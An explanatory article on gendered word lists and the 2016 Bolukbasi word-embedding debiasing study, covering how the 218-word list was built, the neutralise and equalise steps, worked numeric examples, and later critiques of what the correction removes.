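# Gendered word lists from word embeddings: the 2016 Bolukbasi study and the building of gender-term tables

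## What is a gendered word list, and what do word embeddings have to do with it?

A gendered word list contains words that mark a person or an animal as male, female or another gender, such as "she", "uncle", "chairwoman" and "stallion". Some lists contain only the words, while a gender-term table has more columns for details such as each word's counterpart for another gender, a neutral alternative, or a note on its sense or source. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, compiled the list that many later ones are based on. Its starting version has 218 entries, from "he" to "ballerina". The researchers were studying word embeddings, which represent words as strings of numbers, and needed the list to reduce gender bias in one.

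### What a table looks like, and who wants one

The rows below come from three tables. *MisgenderMender* (2024), a study of software that detects and corrects misgendering (referring to someone with a gendered term that does not match their gender), made its table by running the 2016 list through the language model GPT-4. Bartl and Leavy assembled theirs in *Towards Lexical Gender Inference* (2022) to test a program that looks words up in dictionaries. The third comes from *Do language models practice what they preach?* (2024), which is about the reform of gendered language.

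| Feminine | Masculine | Neutral | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| girl | boy | child | *MisgenderMender* |
| queen | king | monarch | *MisgenderMender* |
| headmistress | headmaster | head teacher | Bartl and Leavy |
| widow | widower | (blank) | Bartl and Leavy |
| weatherwoman | weatherman | meteorologist | *Do language models practice what they preach?* |

Even among these five rows, some gendered words have no exact neutral equivalent. "Child" can replace "girl" or "boy", but parents also use it for a grown son or daughter. English has no settled neutral word for someone whose spouse has died. "Meteorologist" is not an exact match for "weatherman" because a meteorologist is a scientist and not every weatherman is one.

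Researchers want such lists mostly for counting gendered words in text. Bartl and Leavy cite a 2019 study by Zhao and colleagues, who counted "he" and "she" in a billion-word collection of text and found that masculine pronouns dominated. *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (2026) uses a lexicon of 139 masculine, 127 feminine and 112 neutral terms to count gendered language in model output.

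Engineers use tables of gendered words to change the text a language model learns from. Some swap every masculine word for its feminine counterpart and vice versa, so that the text contains both versions of a sentence. Others replace gendered words with neutral ones. *From 'Showgirls' to 'Performers'* (2024) lists 692 pairs for doing this, such as "crewman" and "crew member", or "hitman" and "assassin". The research team wrote the neutral forms themselves, because no official list exists.

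An editor can use the same table to find neutral wording, and software can now do part of that job. The Neutral Rewriter, which Vanmassenhove and colleagues built in 2021, turns "mailman" into "mail carrier" and "freshman" into "first-year student". The simplest correction program in *MisgenderMender* works in much the same way, replacing a term of the wrong gender with the entry from an acceptable column. A program like this can't replace a term if the entry in that column is blank.

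### Words as strings of numbers

In the 1950s, linguists including Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth observed that words with similar meanings tend to appear in similar contexts. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, give the example of "ongchoi". Someone who has never seen the word but reads that ongchoi is delicious sautéed with garlic and superb over rice will guess that it is a leafy green, because spinach and chard appear in similar sentences.

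A computer can make a crude version of the same guess by counting. For each word, it records how often certain other words occur nearby, say within four words on either side. The resulting row of numbers is a vector. Here are some invented counts:

| | near "throne" | near "he" | near "she" |
|---|---|---|---|
| king | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| queen | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| man | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| woman | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| aunt | 0 | 1 | 6 |
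| nurse | 0 | 2 | 6 |

The usual measure of how alike two vectors are is the cosine of the angle between them:

cosine(v, w) = (v · w) / (|v| × |w|)

The top of the fraction is the dot product, which is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching entries. The bottom is the product of their lengths, where a vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Without dividing by length, common words would look similar to everything because they have large counts everywhere. A cosine of 1 means the two vectors point the same way, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions.

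For "king" and "queen" the dot product is 8×8 + 7×1 + 1×7 = 78. Each vector has length √114, so the cosine is 78/114, or about 0.68. For "man" and "woman" it is 15/51, about 0.29. The contrasts can be starker with real counts from Wikipedia. Jurafsky and Martin get a cosine of 0.996 for "information" and "digital" but 0.018 for "information" and "cherry".

Vectors also allow a kind of arithmetic. Take "king", subtract "man" and add "woman":

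(8, 7, 1) − (1, 7, 1) + (1, 1, 7) = (8, 1, 7)

The answer is the vector for "queen", so man is to king as woman is to queen. The sum comes out exactly because the numbers are invented. In a real embedding, the result is only close to the vector for "queen". Jurafsky and Martin also point out something popular accounts tend to omit, which is that the vector nearest the result is usually one of the three input words or a variant of one, so the program has to exclude those before it answers.

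Modern word embeddings consist of learned numbers rather than raw counts. The program word2vec, which produced the embedding in the 2016 study, gives each word a list of numbers called a vector. It learns these numbers by trying to tell pairs of words that appear near each other in running text ("apricot" and "jam") from random pairs ("apricot" and "Tolstoy"). After each attempt, it moves the vectors of true neighbours slightly closer together and those of random pairs slightly further apart. Only the vectors are kept after training. The 2016 study used 300 numbers per word, and no single number has a clear meaning such as "royal" or "female".

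These embeddings are static, meaning each word has the same vector in every sentence. A contextual model, such as BERT, computes a new vector each time a word occurs. The difference matters for words with several senses, since a static embedding uses one vector for "mouse" to represent both the rodent and the computer accessory.

The last two rows of the invented table show why anyone working with embeddings would want a gendered word list. The cosine of "aunt" with "woman" is 0.99, and that of "nurse" with "woman" is 0.97. With "man" they are 0.30 and 0.44. Both words are much closer to "woman", but the cosines don't show that only "aunt" is female by definition. Bolukbasi and colleagues wanted to remove the link between "nurse" and women while keeping the one between "queen" and women, so they had to tell their program which words to leave alone.

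### Four things called gender

Most confusion about gendered word lists arises because the word "gender" covers several different properties. In *Toward Gender-Inclusive Coreference Resolution*, Cao and Daumé (2019) distinguish four of these properties. Their paper is about programs that work out which words in a text refer to the same person, where a wrong assumption about gender easily leads to a wrong answer.

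Grammatical gender sorts nouns into classes according to how other words must agree with them. Most linguists hold that English has none, though some contest this. "The tall aunt" and "the tall uncle" use the same article and adjective, while Spanish would change both. A noun's grammatical gender doesn't always match the gender of the person it refers to. In Spanish, "persona" (person) is feminine and "miembro" (member) is usually masculine, whoever is meant. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Measure Gender Representation Bias in Gendered Language* (2024) found 258 feminine and 92 masculine uses of such words in its Spanish texts, so a count by grammatical gender would include 258 feminine mentions that might refer to anyone.

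An expression has referential gender when it refers to an actual person and presents that person as female, male or neither. For example, "she" has referential gender in "She called this morning". "Policeman" has it when the word refers to a particular man, but not in "every policeman needs to hold others accountable", where it refers to no one in particular.

Lexical gender is part of a word's meaning, whether or not the word refers to a particular person. Cao and Daumé give the example "Every son loves his parents". The sentence isn't about a particular son, but "his" sounds right because "son" is masculine in meaning. "Mother" and "Mrs." are feminine in the same way.

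Social gender comes from roles and expectations. Many people who hear "My cousin is a librarian" will picture a woman, even though neither "cousin" nor "librarian" specifies a gender.

English gendered word lists mostly collect lexical gender, but nearly all of them add the pronouns, which Bartl and Leavy class as referential. Combining the two is practical, but it can lead people to mistakenly infer a person's gender from a pronoun. Dev, Monajatipoor and colleagues (2021) point out in *Harms of Gender Exclusivity and Challenges in Non-Binary Representation in Language Technologies* that some non-binary people use "he" or "she", some people who use "they" are not non-binary, and some people use several sets of pronouns, as did six of the 19 non-binary respondents to their survey. This mistake is common in research too. Cao and Daumé reviewed about 150 language-processing papers that mention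 gender, and only three of the 27 that dealt with both linguistic and social gender kept them apart.

### Gendered by meaning, or only by association

What belongs on a gendered word list depends on the distinction between lexical gender and social gender. "Aunt" has lexical gender because gender is part of its meaning. "Nurse" has only a social gender, a statistical or stereotyped association that is not part of its definition. A quick test is to add a gender to the word and see whether it adds information. "Female aunt" is redundant, but "female nurse" and "male nurse" are both informative.

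Counting phrases such as "female nurse" would be a poor way to find the association between gender and occupation. Bolukbasi and colleagues note that "male nurse" is several times more frequent in text than "female nurse", because writers tend not to state the gender they expect. A simple count would therefore link nursing with men. Word embeddings partly avoid this problem because they draw on all the contexts in which a word appears.

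Dictionaries offer a better test of whether a word is gendered. Merriam-Webster defines "nun" as "a woman belonging to a religious order", so the word is feminine by definition. But definitions also reflect lexicographers' habits. When Bartl and Leavy used a program to find gendered words in three online dictionaries, it labelled "nurse", "soprano" and "menopause" feminine, though they regard all three as neutral. They count "menopause" as neutral because some people who go through it are not women. The 2016 list includes "menopause", so the two teams disagree about whether gender is part of that word's meaning.

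"Actor" is more disputed. Cao and Daumé observe that "actress" is female by meaning, while "actor" may be male only by association, or male by meaning in some varieties of English. Bartl and Leavy left the pair out of their table for that reason. The 2016 starting list includes "actress" but not "actor". *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025) includes both among its 171 pairs of masculine and feminine words. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) lists "actor" and "hero" as male, and "pregnant" as female alongside "woman" and "wife". Such a mixed list may do little harm when measuring which gender a model leans toward, and the study repeats its analysis with only role nouns and pronouns. But treating every "actor" as a man would spoil a count of the men mentioned in a newspaper.

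"Landlord" is also hard to classify. It has a feminine counterpart, "landlady", and "-lord" is masculine in form, but speakers have long used "landlord" for owners of any gender, and some dictionary definitions don't mention gender. Bartl and Leavy mark it masculine, although their own program, following the dictionaries, classified it as neutral. Their neutral alternative, "renter", is doubtful because most readers will take a renter to be the tenant.

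"Beard" is a different sort of problem because it names hair, not a person. Bolukbasi and colleagues cite it as a word with exceptions, since some women have beards, but their list includes both "beard" and "beards." If a gendered word is one whose meaning marks somebody as male or female, "beard" does not qualify, because its link to men is a strong association and not part of its meaning.

Other words are gendered in only one of their senses. "Colt" can mean a young male horse or a make of pistol. "Master" once meant a man in charge of a household and now also means a degree, or anyone highly skilled. A simple list of words cannot record these differences, which is one reason to use a table with a column for senses.

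Some projects don't need to separate words that are gendered by definition from words that are gendered by stereotype. *ProText* (2026), a benchmark for measuring misgendering in long texts, lists both "husband" and "astronaut" as stereotypically masculine, because it needs both kinds of word to catch models that assume a gender. Copying its columns into a gendered word list would mark "astronaut" as male by definition.

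### Measuring how good a list is

Two numbers describe how well a list finds gendered words in text. Precision is the share of flagged words that are truly gendered. Recall, also called coverage, is the share of truly gendered words that the list flags. Take this sentence:

"The landlady told her nephew that the nurse had married a widower."

Suppose four words in a set of twelve are gendered by meaning: "landlady", "her", "nephew" and "widower". A short list contains "her", "nephew" and "nurse". Two of its three words are gendered, so its precision is 2/3, or 67 per cent. It includes two of the four gendered words, so its recall is 50 per cent. Deleting "nurse" would raise precision to 100 per cent without changing recall, while adding "landlady" and "widower" would raise both.

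Accuracy, the share of all words that the list sorts correctly, is a less useful measure because an empty list, which flags nothing, still gets eight of the twelve words right. It would do even better on ordinary prose, where gendered words are much rarer.

Experts disagree on how high recall can go. Cao and Daumé thought it possible to write down a "high coverage" list of the English words that carry lexical gender, and made one by merging lists for learners of English and filtering them by hand. Bartl and Leavy reply that any fixed list misses words and goes out of date. Anyone calculating recall must first decide which words are gendered, so someone who counts "actor" as masculine will get a different recall for the same list than someone who does not.

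## What did the 2016 study find, and why did it need lists of words?

Bolukbasi and colleagues first showed that a popular word embedding contained gender stereotypes, then removed them. They needed the word lists only for the removal.

The researchers used a public embedding of 3 million English words and phrases, trained with word2vec on Google News articles. From the 50,000 most frequent entries, they kept those with fewer than 20 characters and no capital letters, digits or punctuation, which left 26,377 for the main analysis. They scaled every vector to length 1, so that the cosine of two word vectors is their dot product. As judges, they hired workers in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They used only one country because stereotypes vary between cultures, so the ratings reflect what Americans recognise as a stereotype.

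### The gender direction

Subtracting the vector for "he" from the vector for "she" gives an arrow from "he" towards "she". A word's position along that arrow, its projection, shows which of the two it leans towards. When the researchers projected a list of occupations, "homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" came out furthest towards "she", and "maestro", "skipper" and "protege" furthest towards "he". Ten workers then judged whether each occupation was stereotypically female, stereotypically male or neutral. The rank correlation between their ratings and the projections was 0.51, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation between the orders. An embedding learned from web pages by another program, GloVe, ordered the occupations much as the Google News one did (rank correlation 0.81), so the pattern is not limited to one newspaper archive.

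A single pair of words is an unreliable basis for measuring gender, because words can have meanings unrelated to it. "Man" can mean humanity, and it is also a verb and an exclamation. The study therefore combined ten definitional pairs. Three consist of pronouns (she-he, her-his and herself-himself), two of family words (mother-father and daughter-son), four of more general words (woman-man, girl-boy, gal-guy and female-male) and one of first names (Mary-John).

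1. For each pair, find the midpoint of the two vectors and subtract it from both. "She" and "he" become two arrows of equal length that point in opposite directions.
2. Collect the 20 arrows from the ten pairs.
3. Run principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the line along which a set of points spreads out most. That line, as an arrow of length 1, is the gender direction, written *g*.

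One sentence in the paper describes this as an analysis of the ten differences, but according to Responsibly, a Python toolkit that reimplements the study, the original code uses midpoints. This matters because principal component analysis normally begins by subtracting the average of all the points. The average of the ten female-minus-male differences is what they have in common, so subtracting it would remove most of the gender direction. With midpoints, the 20 arrows cancel out, so their average is already zero.

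In the 2016 study, this one line explained most of the variation among the ten pairs. Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026), in *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, found that the leading line explained about 48 per cent of the variation and the first five lines together nearly 80 per cent. A straight line is only a fair first approximation to gender in an embedding.

The study then defined direct bias as the average absolute cosine between *g* and the words that ought to be neutral. For 327 occupations it was 0.08. Two random directions in 300 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.05, so the typical occupation leans only slightly. Occupations at the extremes, such as "nurse" and "maestro", lean much more.

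### The analogy experiment

The study's best-known evidence is a set of analogies. A program received only the words "she" and "he" and searched for other pairs that differ in the same way. It scored each pair of words *x* and *y* like this:

score(x, y) = cos(she − he, x − y) if |x − y| ≤ 1, and otherwise 0

The cosine is high when the vector from *y* to *x* points in nearly the same direction as the vector from "he" to "she". The limit on distance keeps the two words related in meaning. Without it, the best match for most words would be "her".

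Ten workers judged each of the 150 best pairs on whether it made sense as an analogy and whether it reflected a gender stereotype. The study counted 72 pairs as appropriate and 29 as stereotyped. The ratings for five of the pairs show the range.

| Generated pair (she-he) | Workers who called it appropriate | Workers who called it a stereotype |
|---|---|---|
| midwife-doctor | 1 | 10 |
| sewing-carpentry | 2 | 9 |
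| hairdresser-barber | 6 | 5 |
| convent-monastery | 8 | 3 |
| queen-king | 10 | 0 |

The paper gives the threshold for a stereotype as five of the ten workers. However, the ratings in its appendix produce the reported 29 pairs only if the threshold is six. At five, the count would be 38, or a quarter of the pairs instead of a fifth.

The analogy in the paper's title, "man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker", came from the same vector arithmetic that leads from "king" to "queen". The program can't answer with any word in the question, so it can't complete "man is to doctor as woman is to" with "doctor", as an unprejudiced person would. When Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019) removed this restriction in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, the program answered "doctor" to the doctor question and "computer programmer" to the programmer question. The 2016 scoring formula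 has the same limitation, because a pair that repeats one word has no difference to compare and scores zero.

Lifting the restriction does not show that the embedding is free of stereotypes. On a standard test of analogies with known answers, the unrestricted arithmetic scored 21 per cent, down from 74, mostly because it repeated a word from the question. For example, it completed "man is to king as woman is to" with "king". Because it makes this error so often, its answer of "doctor" for a woman is not much evidence either way.

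Nissim and colleagues also showed that the answer changes easily with the settings. They ran the 2016 formula on "man is to doctor as woman is to" with the study's vocabulary cutoff of 50,000 words. A distance limit of 0.8 gave "doctors", 0.9 gave "nurse", the study's own 1.0 gave "midwife" and 1.2 gave "woman". With 100,000 words, the answer was "gynecologist" at all four limits. "Gynecologist" ranks 51,839th by frequency and "computer programmer" 57,255th, so the 50,000-word cutoff had excluded both.

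Nissim and colleagues object to analogies as evidence, but they write plainly that embeddings do encode human biases. Their objection doesn't apply to the ranking of occupations along the she-he line, which involves no analogies. It applies only in part to the 29 stereotyped pairs. They accept that a program given only "she" and "he" leaves less room for the researcher's expectations than one also given "doctor". But the pairs are a selection, and the program had to build each one from two different words, so they don't measure how biased the embedding is as a whole.

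### Removing gender from every word

Ben Schmidt had already tried a simpler correction, which he described in *Rejecting the gender binary* in October 2015. He trained a word2vec embedding on about 14 million student reviews of teachers, then removed the he-she and man-woman differences from every word in it. Before the change, the nearest neighbours of "she" included "lady", "bubbly" and "ditzy". Afterwards "he" was the nearest, "professor" had replaced "teacher", and "guy" had risen from 1,826th place to about sixth. He then matched female-leaning words to male-leaning ones in the altered space and got 377 pairs, including "uncle" and "aunt" but also "genius" and "goddess". Bolukbasi and colleagues credit this as independent work with a similar but simpler method.

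Schmidt needed no list because he wanted to see what language would look like without gender. His approach makes "she" and "he" near-synonyms, along with "queen" and "king", but a search engine or a translation program has to keep those words distinct. The 2016 method therefore begins by dividing the vocabulary into gender-specific words, which keep their gender, and gender-neutral words, which lose it. Listing the gender-specific words is less work because there are far fewer of them. The researchers used a classifier to extend their starting list to 6,449 entries across the full vocabulary of 3 million, and treated every other word as neutral.

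### Neutralise and equalise

The correction has two steps. *Neutralise* applies to every word that is not on the gender-specific list. Write w_g for the part of a word's vector *w* that lies along the gender direction:

w_g = (w · g) g

The step subtracts that part and stretches what remains back to length 1:

new w = (w − w_g) / |w − w_g|

*Equalise* applies to listed pairs such as "mother" and "father". It gives both words the same content apart from gender and sets them at equal distances on either side of the neutral point. For a pair *a* and *b*, let *m* be their midpoint, m_g the part of *m* along the gender direction, and n = m − m_g the rest. Then

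new a = n + √(1 − |n|²) × (a_g − m_g) / |a_g − m_g|

and the same formula with *b* in place of *a* gives the new *b*. The fraction is an arrow of length 1 that points to the female side for one word and to the male side for the other. The square root makes the new vector come out at length 1.

A small example with invented vectors shows why the method needs both steps. The first number in each vector is its position along the gender direction, with female positive. The second stands for family and the third for hospital work.

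- mother: (0.64, 0.60, 0.48)
- father: (−0.80, 0.60, 0)
- nurse: (0.60, 0, 0.80)
- mums: (0.60, 0.80, 0)

Neutralising "nurse" sets its first number to zero, leaving (0, 0, 0.80), which becomes (0, 0, 1) when rescaled to length 1. Its cosine is now 0.48 with "mother" and 0 with "father", so it is still closer to "mother". This is because mothers, but not fathers, appeared in connection with hospitals in the text used to make these vectors.

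Equalising corrects this. The midpoint of "mother" and "father" is (−0.08, 0.60, 0.24), and removing its gender part leaves (0, 0.60, 0.24). The squared length of that vector is 0.4176, so each word needs a gender part of size √(1 − 0.4176), or about 0.76, to have length 1. "Mother" becomes (0.76, 0.60, 0.24) and "father" becomes (−0.76, 0.60, 0.24). "Nurse" now has a cosine of 0.24 with each.

"Mums" is gendered by meaning, so it should be on the list. The last two rows of this table show the results with and without it.

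| Word | Cosine with "mother" | Cosine with "father" |
|---|---|---|
| nurse, before | 0.77 | −0.48 |
| nurse, after both steps | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| mums, before | 0.86 | 0.00 |
| mums, on the list | 0.94 | 0.02 |
| mums, missing from the list | 0.60 | 0.60 |

If the list lacks "mums", the program treats it as a gender-neutral word like "nurse", and the corrected embedding places it exactly as close to "fathers" as to "mothers". If "nurse" is on the list by mistake, it keeps its whole gender stereotype. The program doesn't flag either error.

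The study's word lists missed "mums". In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) removed all the listed words from the vocabulary and looked for the strongest gender leanings among the remaining, supposedly neutral words. "Mums" was near the top on the female side and "hero" on the male side. The 218-word starting list contains "moms" and "heroine".

Bolukbasi and colleagues acknowledge that equalising can do harm even with a perfect word list. For example, English speakers "grandfather" a regulation when they exempt existing cases from it, but "grandmother" has no such use, and equalising the two nouns erases that difference. They also propose a gentler method, soft debiasing, which balances removing gender against keeping all the original similarities, but it removed fewer stereotypes.

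### How well the correction worked

After both steps, the researchers generated 150 new she-he pairs and had workers rate them. The number of stereotyped pairs fell from 29 (19 per cent) to 9 (6 per cent). With a threshold of five workers instead of six, it would have fallen from 38 to 13, about the same proportion. The number of appropriate pairs and the scores on standard tests of word similarity and analogy hardly changed. The completion of "he is to doctor as she is to" changed from "nurse" to "physician".

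Part of this fall follows from the arithmetic. After equalising, "she" and "he" differ only along the gender direction, and two neutralised words do not differ along it. A pair such as nurse-surgeon must therefore score zero, however much the words differ in other ways. Only pairs with at least one word from the gender-specific list can still appear. All nine surviving stereotyped pairs, including hostess-bartender, ballerina-dancer and salesperson-salesman, contain such a word.

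Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, asked a harder question: how many of the original analogies survive the correction? They used word2vec vectors trained on Wikipedia and the 2016 study's own examples of appropriate and biased analogies. Among the strongly gendered analogies, the 2016 procedure kept 16.5 per cent of the appropriate ones and 80.0 per cent of the biased ones, which is the reverse of its purpose. They blame the extended list, which contains entries such as "wolf_cub" and "Au_Lait". (They also name "godfather" as missing, although the printed starting list includes it.)

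Ethayarajh and colleagues then kept the same subtraction but changed which words it applied to. They built a second direction from stereotyped pairs such as doctor-midwife, and neutralised a word only if it leaned further along that direction than along the gender direction. This kept 94.9 per cent of the appropriate analogies and 36.7 per cent of the biased ones. This is the best evidence that the result depends more on the word list than on the geometry. Their rule does not need a list of gendered words, but someone still has to supply the stereotyped pairs.

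Dev and Phillips (2019), in *Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors*, disagree that the method needs a list. They subtracted the gender direction from all 100,000 words of a GloVe embedding, as Schmidt had done with his, and report that this reduced bias more than the 2016 procedure. They suspect that gendered words lose little besides their gender, which is fine for some purposes. But they acknowledge that "he" and "she" would end up in almost the same place. Anyone who needs a program to tell the two apart still has to list the words to leave unchanged.

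### What survives the correction

Gonen and Goldberg's main finding is more serious than a few missing words, because they argue that the correction hides gender associations but leaves them recoverable. Before correction, "nurse" is closer to "woman" than to "man". Afterwards it is no closer to one than the other, but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", which were also closer to "woman" before correction.

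Removing the gender direction leaves nearly all the distances between occupations unchanged. The cosine similarity of two words is the product of their gender components plus the contribution of everything else. For two occupations with the average component of 0.08, the gender direction contributes only 0.08 × 0.08, or about 0.006.

They tested this on the corrected Google News embedding, with the listed gendered words removed, and always used the original embedding to decide which gender a word had leaned toward.

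| Test | Original embedding | Corrected embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Sort the 1,000 most gender-leaning words into two groups by similarity alone; share that match their original leaning | 99.9% | 92.5% |
| Correlation between a word's original leaning and the leaning of its neighbours | 0.741 | 0.686 |
| The same correlation for professions only | 0.747 | 0.606 |
| Train a classifier on 1,000 leaning words and predict the leaning of 4,000 others | 98.25% | 88.88% |

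Guessing would score about 50 per cent in the first and last tests. They also compared common first names, such as Amy and John, with words for family and career, for arts and mathematics, and for arts and science. The stereotyped associations were still statistically significant in all three comparisons, though only just in the last (p = 0.0467). They got similar results with a GloVe embedding that another team had trained from the start to confine gender to a single number.

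One can dispute how much of this is gender bias. The words nearest the extremes included "bra" and "breastfeeding" on one side and "rookie" and "training camp" on the other, so some of the grouping may reflect subject matter, such as clothing and sport. One stated goal of the 2016 study was to preserve such groups, so that fashion words would stay close to other fashion words. The study also described "indirect bias", such as "receptionist" being nearer to "softball" than to "football", and reported a few improved examples but did not measure how much of this bias remained. Gonen and Goldberg answer with the example of a program that screens job applications. Even without the words "he" or "she" in its input, the program can still learn to prefer male candidates, because words typical of men's CVs remain close together. Their point holds for that use, whether or not the grouping is called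 gender bias.

They accept that the correction does what its definition requires, and call it a "perfect solution" to the narrow problem of removing the gender direction from words that are not gendered. In Responsibly's implementation, direct bias falls from 0.073 to practically zero. Kresin and colleagues found the same for word2vec, GloVe and fastText when they removed only the leading line. They also measured wider associations by comparing sets of words, much as Gonen and Goldberg did with names. These associations changed slowly and irregularly even as more lines were removed, and removing each further line also moved words away from their original neighbours. The results of such comparisons can depend on the words chosen, as Ethayarajh and colleagues showed by making "door" come out as more male or more female than "curtain" with different sets of gendered words.

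### Does anyone still correct embeddings this way?

Researchers use the projection method in later work. *FairLangProc* (2025), a Python package for fairness in language processing, includes it and requires a list of word pairs from the user. Sugino and Itoh (2025), in *Visualization for interactively adjusting the de-bias effect of word embedding*, applied it to Japanese vectors trained on Wikipedia. They multiply a word's gender component by a number between 0 and 1 before subtracting it, so a user can remove only half of it, for example, and choose a different strength for each news category. They made the strength adjustable because full removal can damage a word's meaning, and the damage differed greatly between categories.

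Researchers have also applied the same subtraction to the internal numbers that language models compute as they read. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) applies it to race and gender in models that assess job candidates. It usually starts from the difference between a model's average internal states for two groups of inputs, such as CVs with men's and women's names, instead of from ten word pairs.

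The problem Gonen and Goldberg found also appears in language models. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) describes tests on Meta's Llama-2-7B in which researchers edited the model's internal state to switch it from one gender to the other. A newly trained classifier could recover the original gender in 78 per cent of cases without any edit and in 89 to 99 per cent after three standard edits. The study's own method reduced this to 63 per cent but lost some information about the person's profession.

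Later work has also had to deal with the problem of which words to spare. *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts* (2026) criticizes the early methods for applying the same change to every word, even where a sentence needs the gender because it is about a particular person. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) tries to remove only the stereotype. Its data give each profession one score for how male it is by stereotype (high for "plumber", low for "nurse") and another for how male it is in fact (high for "waiter", low for "waitress"). Two established removal methods greatly reduced the model's use of both scores, while the new method reduced its use of the stereotype score and preserved its use of the factual one.

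## How were the 2016 lists made, and what is on them?

The 2016 correction is based on 218 words that the researchers chose by hand. They started with the embedding's vocabulary, used a dictionary to narrow it to a few hundred candidates, and picked the 218 from those. They used the word vectors only afterwards, to train a classifier with the 218 words as examples. The classifier then produced the longer list by finding similar entries among 3 million.

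### From 26,377 words to 218

Bolukbasi and colleagues set out the procedure in an appendix.

1. They took the 26,377 lower-case words and phrases that remained after they filtered the embedding's vocabulary.
2. They looked up each one in WordNet, a dictionary-like database that psychologists and linguists at Princeton University began in 1985. Where a word had several senses, they used only the definition of the most frequent one.
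3. They kept a word if that definition contained any of 14 words, in the singular or plural: female, male, woman, man, girl, boy, sister, brother, daughter, son, grandmother, grandfather, wife or husband.
4. They went through the resulting hundreds of words and kept those they judged clearly gender-specific.

The filter in the first step removed titles such as "Mr." and "Mrs." because it excluded any word with a capital letter or a full stop. It also removed first names, which are capitalized. The second step leaves out any word that is gendered only in a less common sense. The researchers' example is "nursing", which they treat as neutral when it means the profession but female when it means breastfeeding. A static embedding has only one vector for the word, so they had to classify it as either gendered or neutral.

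The fourth step was necessary because a definition can mention men or women when the word itself is neutral. WordNet defines "mating" as "the act of pairing a male and female for reproductive purposes", so the search found it and the researchers removed it. They also removed words for clothing. WordNet defines "vest" as a men's undergarment, but people of every gender wear vests. When in doubt, the researchers classed a word as neutral.

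That rule suited the researchers' goal of improving web search. They imagine a search for a computer science PhD student at Carnegie Mellon University, where two students' pages differ only in the names John and Mary. An embedding that places "computer programmer" nearer to male names could rank John's page higher. Leaving a doubtful word off the list removes its gender leaning, so it can no longer affect the ranking this way, while a listed word keeps its leaning. Someone counting the gendered words in a novel doesn't have this reason to leave doubtful words out. The researchers call their selection "subjective" and advise adapting it to each use.

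### Entries the procedure cannot explain

The list has eight pronouns and begins with "he", "his", "her" and "she". None of the eight could have passed the dictionary step as described, because WordNet contains only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. Two of them, "he" and "his", do appear in WordNet, but as different words. "He", for example, is the symbol for helium. Pedersen's *A WordNet Stop List* includes both in its collection of function words that have obscure and unrelated WordNet senses, such as "at", which WordNet lists as the chemical element astatine and as a unit of Laotian money.

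Thirteen of the 218 entries are phrases. A dictionary might well define "prostate cancer" and "ovarian cancer", but it probably wouldn't define the other 11, which include "estranged wife", "eldest son" and "ex girlfriend".

The 14 search words also leave out "mother" and "father". The search would therefore miss "mom" in a dictionary that defines it as an informal word for a mother, yet "mom", "mommy", "mama" and "ma" are all on the list.

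The researchers must have added some words in another way, although they describe the manual work only as choosing from the candidates. The additions don't harm the list, which would be useless without "she". But anyone who follows the four steps exactly will get a different list.

### Reading the 218 words

The entries fall roughly into five groups. The counts come from sorting the printed list by hand, and a few words, such as "stud", could go in more than one group.

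| Kind of entry | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| People | 160 | wife, uncle, congresswoman, bloke, ballerina |
| Animals | 16 | mare, bull, hen, deer |
| Pronouns | 8 | she, himself, hers |
| Bodies, hormones and medicine | 16 | uterus, testosterone, menopause, viagra |
| Institutions, family states, ideas and other words | 18 | monastery, fraternity, fatherhood, feminism |

Nearly half of the words for people refer to relatives, spouses and partners. Nine of the 16 animal words refer to horses ("colt", "filly", "gelding" and so on), probably because the embedding was trained on news articles and newspapers cover racing. Every word for a person refers to either a man or a woman.

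"Deer" is a mistake. The search probably picked it up because WordNet's only definition of the animal, reproduced on HyperDic's *deer* page, contains the word "male": deer are "distinguished from Bovidae by the male's having solid deciduous antlers". (Bovidae is the family of cattle, sheep and antelopes.) The hand check missed it. "Lion" probably got in the same way, through a mention of the male's mane, though it does have a feminine counterpart in "lioness". The error affected the new she-he pairs that the researchers generated from the corrected embedding, which included deer-elk and elephant-lion. Of the ten workers who judged each pair, one thought deer-elk made sense and none thought elephant-lion did.

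"Viagra", "feminism", "monastery", "barbershop" and "dowry" really are connected with men or women, but none of them marks anyone as male or female, so by the definition of lexical gender they do not belong on the list. Including them can be defended by the study's own criterion, which is that a listed word should keep its gender component. A search engine, for example, may do better if "viagra" stays nearer to "men" than to "women". But someone who borrows the list to count references to men would wrongly count a sentence about a monastery's roof.

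The researchers also broke their own rule about doubtful words. Their appendix names three words that have exceptions: "beard", "estrogen" (men have small amounts of the hormone) and "rabbi" (some Jewish congregations recognise women as rabbis). The list includes "beard" and "estrogen" but not "rabbi". Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers call "beard" arguably gender-specific.

Many words appear in the list without their counterparts. These omissions are harder to spot than the mistakes, and they matter more to anyone who reuses the list.

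| On the list | Not on the list |
|---|---|
| actress, waitress, heroine, goddess, matriarch | actor, waiter, hero, god, patriarch |
| witch, hostess, heiress | wizard, host, heir |
| godfather, boyhood, brotherhood, salesman | godmother, girlhood, sisterhood, saleswoman |
| bull, lion | cow, lioness |

Some of these gaps may come from the filter, which dropped anything outside the 50,000 most frequent entries, but the filter cannot explain the first row. "Actor", "waiter", "hero", "god" and "patriarch" all appear in the pairs that the study generated from its filtered vocabulary, so either the dictionary search or the hand selection left them out.

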